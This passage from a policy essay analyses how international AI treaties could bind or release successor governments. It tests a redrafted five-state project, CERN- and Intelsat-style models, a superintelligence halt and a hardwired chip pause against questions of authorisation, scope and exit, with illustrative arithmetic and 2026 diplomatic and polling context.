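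A treaty need not do equally well on every question. Strong authorisation can justify a longer wait before a country may leave, because fewer voters are likely to feel that the treaty denied them their turn to decide, and the option to leave early can make up for a narrow vote. A weak aim is harder to offset. If a treaty only protects one party's domestic policy, an aim that the legitimacy test described earlier would rule out, neither a large majority nor a careful review is a good reason to hold the next parliament to it.

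### Redrafting Country A's treaty

Country A's treaty passes the test of aim, because five states together can build something that none could build alone. It fails the test of authorisation because the vote was so close, and the test of exit because a majority elected in year 4 cannot withdraw the country within its own term. The treaty's governing board can add large new commitments without any parliament's approval. The treaty does not provide for temporary relief or an independent report.

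Suppose each of the five members contributes 400 million euros a year. Under the original terms, an opposition that wins in year 4 and leaves as soon as it can will pay for another eight years, or 3.2 billion euros. The following terms would give it a real choice.

| Subject | Original treaty | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | One vote, 52 to 48 | The same vote, but the parliament elected in year 4 must vote on whether to continue |
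| First notice | Year 10 | Year 4, directly after the election |
| Earliest release | Year 12 | Year 6 |
| New commitments | Governing board decides | A member's parliament may opt out of any large one |
| Temporary relief | None | A member may postpone one year's contribution, repay it with interest, and not do so again for three years |
| Independent report | None | To all five parliaments in year 3, before Country A votes |
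| Duties after exit | None specified | For three years, protect shared designs and build no system that all five members judged too dangerous |

If the new parliament votes to leave, the government must give notice at once. Country A then pays its normal contribution for two more years, which comes to 800 million euros. It also pays its one-fifth share of the cost of existing contracts that the project cannot cancel. If those contracts cost 1 billion euros, its share is 200 million. Its total bill is then 1 billion euros, less than a third of what it would have paid under the original terms. It does not compensate its partners for profits they expected to make.

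A two-year notice period is a compromise. Partners that need longer to replace Country A's staff would prefer four years, but then the majority elected in year 4 would have to remain in the project for its whole term. The notice period should end well before the next election, so that the government that promised to leave is still in office to complete the departure and answer for it. Parliament can reverse the decision until the withdrawal takes effect.

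The first government could still try to trap its successor by signing large contracts just before the election. The redraft should leave contracts from the final year out of the exit payment unless three-fifths of Country A's parliament approved them. If the project has built a computing centre in Country A, its partners should be able to use it throughout the notice period and then remove their equipment. The partners should also keep a full copy of the data elsewhere from the start.

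The duties that continue after exit are a narrow survival clause. They leave Country A free to stop paying and to run its own research, and they end in year 9. An opposition that objects to the project's cost can probably accept them. One that disputes the danger has a stronger complaint, because it must obey the ban for a year after the election in year 8.

The partners lose some certainty. If each of the five members had an independent 10% chance of leaving at its first opportunity, all five would stay only 59% of the time, but at least four would stay 92% of the time. The project should therefore be able to continue with four members, even if a spare site and duplicate staff make it more expensive. Partners may also hold back their largest investments until Country A has voted in year 4. That could delay the project by several years, which might be the strongest reason to refuse these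 terms in a field that moves as quickly as AI.

The first government can avoid much of that delay by winning over part of the opposition. The treaty could let a country skip the vote after the election and postpone its first notice to year 8 if three-fifths of its parliament approve membership at the start. In a parliament of 100, the government would need eight more votes than it has. It would probably have to offer something for them, such as a lower contribution or a stricter limit on what the project may build. The parties would settle this before ratification, while Country A can still change the text.

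## Three AI agreements put to the test

No government has yet signed an AI treaty that would bind its successors for as long as Country A's would. By late November 2026, diplomacy on advanced AI had produced declarations, talks and plans for further talks, but researchers had published designs for agreements that would bind states much more tightly.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. A declaration like this shows other governments what its signatories want but creates no legal duty. A day after the declaration was adopted, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

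The United States and China went a little further. They held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue, with another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), don't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

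The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. The published results of the November summit in Shenzhen were more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi Jinping's call for coordination on safety risks but doesn't mention the incident channel.

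Bessent described one further result on his return. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A spoken promise can bind a state in international law if the state meant it to, but without an agreed text a later president could easily deny that this promise was binding.

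The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary as well. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but a company that ignored it would not break any law.

Nothing Trump has agreed with China restricts a later majority. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). One Democratic member, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Congress could pass such a law without breaching anything agreed with China, though Trump could veto it. A later president could also lawfully end the dialogue.

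### A joint project on CERN's or Intelsat's terms

Proposals for a joint AI project usually take CERN or Intelsat as their model. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pools its members' money for machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Intelsat began as an intergovernmental consortium that built a global system of communications satellites.

CERN's convention took effect in 1954 and let no member leave for the first seven years. Members can now leave at the end of the year in which they give notice, or a year later if they give notice in the last three months of the year. The minimum term protected the laboratory while its founders were building it, and a founding member with elections every four years had to wait through one or two of them before it could leave. Because the seven years ran from the start of the convention, the term has restricted nobody since 1961,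 including states that joined later. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain at the end of that decade. The laboratory kept operating after both exits, and Spain returned in 1983.

CERN's members have also been able to stay out of large additions. In 1968 Britain's Labour government declined to help build a much bigger accelerator. A Conservative government reversed the decision in December 1970, after engineers had found a cheaper design. Britain remained a member throughout, so two governments could disagree about expansion without reconsidering membership. The opt-out in Country A's redrafted treaty would work in much the same way.

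Intelsat's founders put off the hardest questions by starting in 1964 with interim agreements, which gave an American company, Comsat, about 61% of the shares and matching voting power. They then negotiated permanent terms that reduced American control and took effect in 1973. An AI project could likewise start quickly under a short interim agreement and leave any long commitment to parliaments elected later. But this protects later voters only if states can still practically refuse the permanent terms when the interim period ends. By 1973 Intelsat's satellites were already carrying calls, so a state that disliked the permanent terms would have had to give up a working system.

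The comparison with CERN and Intelsat is weakest in accounting for AI's dangers. CERN publishes its results, and a state that left Intelsat could not take a satellite with it. A state that leaves an AI project could take designs for a powerful system, so Country A's redraft keeps a few duties in force after exit. Those duties would do little harm if AI proves less dangerous than expected, and the members would still have their computing centre. If AI proves more dangerous, the project itself may be the main source of the danger, so its members need a way to stop it quickly.

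Majority voting is not well suited to catching dangerous training runs. Suppose each of five members has a 60% chance of recognising that a run is dangerous, independently of the others, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. If suspending a run takes three votes, the members will stop about 68% of dangerous runs and 1% of safe ones. If it takes two, they will stop about 91% of dangerous runs and 8% of safe ones. Letting two members suspend a run for a few months would therefore catch more dangers, and the harm from false alarms would be modest. A new government that distrusts the project would also have some influence over it, provided it could persuade one partner.

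The treaty would bind only its members. The host country and the members' own researchers would gain most, as would the richest member if votes were weighted by contributions, as they were at Intelsat. A new majority in a small member state might then be able to leave the project but do little to change it.

### A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

Other proposals would stop the most dangerous work instead of sharing it. One detailed, published draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, measured by the total number of calculations, and ban certain kinds of research, while people could keep using today's safer applications. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners use them for.

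The draft sets no end date for the halt, which would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. This protects against the treaty expiring while the danger remains, but somebody has to decide when members have met the condition. If both leading powers had to agree, either could prolong the halt by disputing the evidence, and a government that believed it was behind in AI would have a motive to do so. It would be safer for later voters if the halt lapsed after perhaps four years unless each member's parliament voted to renew it, with an independent scientific report before the vote.

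Exit raises a similar problem. Suppose the halt let members withdraw on twelve months' notice under a supreme-interests clause, as many arms control treaties do. An American majority elected on a promise to resume AI development could leave well within its term, but the other members would probably regard its departure as a threat to their survival. They might cut off its supply of chips, or resume their own programmes before the notice ran out. This kind of exit right would let voters lawfully choose to leave, but the consequences for them would probably be severe.

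The partnership is also unequal in a way that most of the treaties discussed so far were not. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out of office, so the complaint that a treaty frustrates later voters would arise mainly in the democratic member states. China's leaders could change policy whenever they wished. If the treaty timed withdrawal to American elections, only the American commitment would come into doubt on a known date. A review on fixed dates for all members would be fairer and still give each new American government an early decision.

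The ban on research needs a stronger defence than the limit on training, because it could apply to a scientist who owns no unusual hardware and it restricts what people may investigate and publish. A plausible international reason for the ban is that more efficient training methods could make the limit on computing power useless, but this justifies banning only research into such methods. A governing body that could add new fields to the ban would be taking decisions that parliaments should keep. The agreement could let it add a field for a year in an emergency, after which the addition would lapse unless the members' parliaments approved it.

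If the danger turned out to be small, everyone, including people in countries that never joined, would have lost any benefits better AI could have brought to medicine or the economy. If it turned out to be larger than expected, a limit on training might not be enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. It rates new methods and inference scaling, which improves a finished model's answers by giving it more computing time, as "almost impossible" to reverse. A treaty that monitored only training could miss such progress.

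Companies that already sell advanced models would gain from a halt, because newcomers could not build better ones. Rival states could each think the other gained more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" over China. A halt would stop the United States from extending that lead and China from closing it.

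### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed building a pause into hardware. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, described the pause in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) as "temporary but durable", lasting perhaps ten years. Three of the researchers wrote in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

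The proposal relies on the difference between training a model and running it, which is called inference. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its answers. Under the pause, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead, some with the weights of an approved model built permanently into the circuits. As the new chips became available, states would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

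This is feasible because there are few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms produce the special memory. Large-scale cheating would be difficult. According to an estimate in *Mint*, training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to convince inspectors that all those chips were being used for something else.

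The same concentration creates a problem of consent. If the few states that host these suppliers agreed on a pause with the United States and China, India and Brazil could not buy training chips, whatever their voters and parliaments decided. They would have no treaty to leave because they would not have signed one. The agreement could partly meet this objection by giving other states votes on which models to approve and access to the results of permitted research.

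A new majority's power to reverse the pause would shrink over time. Early on, a country that left could go back to using the old chips still in its data centres. After the phase-out, it would need new ones. Factories would still be making inference-only chips, but they would have to change designs to make training chips. If that took a year and they then supplied 25,000 training chips a month, a country that needed 300,000 would wait two years. If the treaty also required two years' notice before production could restart, a government with a four-year term would face the voters again before it could begin one large training run.

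Even that assumes the factories would cooperate. A majority in the Netherlands or Taiwan would have some control over a supplier, although neither country could make advanced chips without parts from elsewhere. A majority in Canada would depend on other governments even after its withdrawal became lawful, but the supplier states could end the pause for everyone by resuming production. The right to leave would therefore be worth much more to some electorates than to others.

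One remedy is to divide the commitment at the point where it becomes hard to undo. Governments could first agree to stop making training chips, then require a second vote in each parliament, after an election, before retiring the existing ones. The paper also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. These could keep engineers in practice and produce evidence about whether the pause was still necessary, but they would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to break the pause.

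If the danger proved small, the wait for new chips would prolong the mistake. The chips' permanence could also become a weakness if the danger proved larger, because engineers cannot correct weights built into a circuit as they can ordinary software. If an approved model turned out to help people plan biological attacks, its owners could add outside filters or replace the chips, but they could not retrain the model on the existing chips.

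More efficient training could also defeat the pause before its ten years ended. If the number of chips needed for a given model halved every year, a model that took 300,000 chips at the start would take about 9,400 after five years and about 300 after ten, and 300 chips are much easier to hide. States would then have to end the pause or extend it to ever smaller computers, and voters who accepted controls on giant data centres would not have agreed to controls on ordinary laboratories.

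The paper acknowledges that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stopped them. These companies would no longer have to spend heavily on new models and would face no new competitors at the frontier. They would therefore have the money and the motive to lobby for extending the pause, even after the original reason for it had gone. A levy on their extra profits would compensate the public and weaken that motive.

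The six-part test gives different results for the three proposals, even though all of them have a serious international aim.

| Part | Joint project on CERN's terms | Halt on superintelligence | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Good if parliaments vote again after an interim period | Good in the United States if two-thirds of the Senate consents | Poor for states that only buy chips |
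| Aim | Clear | Clear if the danger is serious | Clear if the danger is serious |
| Scope | Good if the board cannot add large projects alone | Doubtful for broad research bans | Doubtful for harmless training outside the preserves |
| Evidence | Needs assessors from outside the project | Needs assessors whom both powers trust | Needs enough permitted research to test the danger |
| Revision | Members can opt out of additions | Easy for numbers, hard for the ban itself | Hard after old chips are gone |
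| Exit | About a year | Lawful but risky on arms control terms | May take years longer in practice than in law |

### What voters have told pollsters

Polls show wide support for limits on AI. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of these, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Both sponsors want such limits, so their choice of questions deserves some caution.

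In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is better evidence of commitment because the question included a trade-off.

None of these questions mentioned an agreement with other countries, how long it would last or how a country could leave. Even the American 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and people who would never accept it. The first group might want a treaty with regular reviews, and the second a permanent ban. If a third of the 64% rejected a ten-year minimum term, support for a treaty with that term would be about 43%.

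The terms of an agreement can change public support for it a great deal. In the British poll on rejoining the European Union, a majority was in favor until the question mentioned losing the country's old exemptions. People may also want their own government to restrict AI but not want foreign governments to have a veto over when the restriction ends.

A pollster could measure support for entrenchment directly by randomly splitting a sample into two groups. One group would consider a halt that their country could leave on one year's notice, and the other would consider the same halt with no exit for ten years. Both would read that China was also joining. The difference in support between the groups would show how many people support a halt only if their country can leave it early. Even a large majority for the ten-year version would reflect opinions formed in a few minutes, so it could encourage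 a parliament to hold a vote but could not replace one.

### The case against binding anyone yet

The most common objection is that a rival might win the race. At a news conference after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he is right, a government that keeps its promise while its partner cheats could lose permanently, and withdrawing from the agreement would come too late to help.

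Anthropic wants governments and companies to have the option of pausing AI development together, but it conceded that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026).

The hardwired pause proposal answers partly with game theory. A state that expects to deal with its partners for many years loses more by cheating than it immediately gains. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to a state that values each year at 90% of the one before. The future years are then worth 90 in total, so a single gain of 30 from cheating isn't worth losing them. But the argument works only if the other states can respond. If cheating brings a permanent advantage worth 15 a year, its future value is 135, which exceeds the 90 from cooperation, and cooperation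 fails.

Monitoring therefore has to detect cheating before the cheater gains a lasting lead. This is possible for now because training requires very large numbers of chips, but only if inspectors know roughly how many chips already exist. The paper concedes that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of chips. Until there is one, the fear of hidden training is a good reason to refuse a long halt, but a much weaker reason to refuse a census.

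Some would avoid the problem by leaving China out. *Звідусіль лунають заклики сповільнити розвиток ШІ, але наскільки це можливо*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал, says Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes limiting coordination to democratic countries and tightening export controls on chips. Partners that can inspect and sue one another may find an agreement easier to keep, but the agreement would restrict only their own voters and leave China, the main competitor, unrestricted. The agreement's success would depend on the export controls, which each government can adopt without a treaty.

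A second group of critics fears concentrated power. The same Ukrainian report quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who told companies calling for a slowdown to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. Some investors accused Anthropic of trying to secure its market position through regulation. The accusation is a reason not to let companies write the limit or decide when to lift it, but a limit could still be right, because a rule can benefit a company and also prevent an accident. A joint project would concentrate power too. Separate national laboratories under common safety rules would spread it but preserve some of the race.

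Critics also warn that the rules may be wrong. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reported that when the American senator called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the pause would be for and argued that it could increase the risk of an AI takeover. Time alone doesn't make a technology safer, and a ban on training could also stop safety research that needs new models. Supporters can reply that protected research sites would let that work continue, but only if the treaty guarantees the sites and their funding from the start.

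Governments could learn more about these risks through measures that are easier to undo. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary American pause, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers until there are rules that allow training to resume. Congress could repeal a law requiring this by an ordinary vote, subject to the president's veto, so it would do very little to bind future governments. But it would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends diplomacy that would keep international cooperation possible without committing anyone to a particular limit yet.

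Waiting also has a drawback, because a later majority may want a restriction that is no longer feasible. *The Closing Window* rates the release of AI models that can act autonomously as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse. It also finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Each year without a register therefore leaves later governments with more chips that nobody can locate.

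A treaty could require members to record the production and sale of advanced chips and to admit inspectors to the few factories that make them. It could also let members withdraw on one year's notice. Such a treaty would bind states to very little, though companies would lose some commercial secrecy. If a later parliament decided a halt was necessary, it would know where most of the new hardware was.
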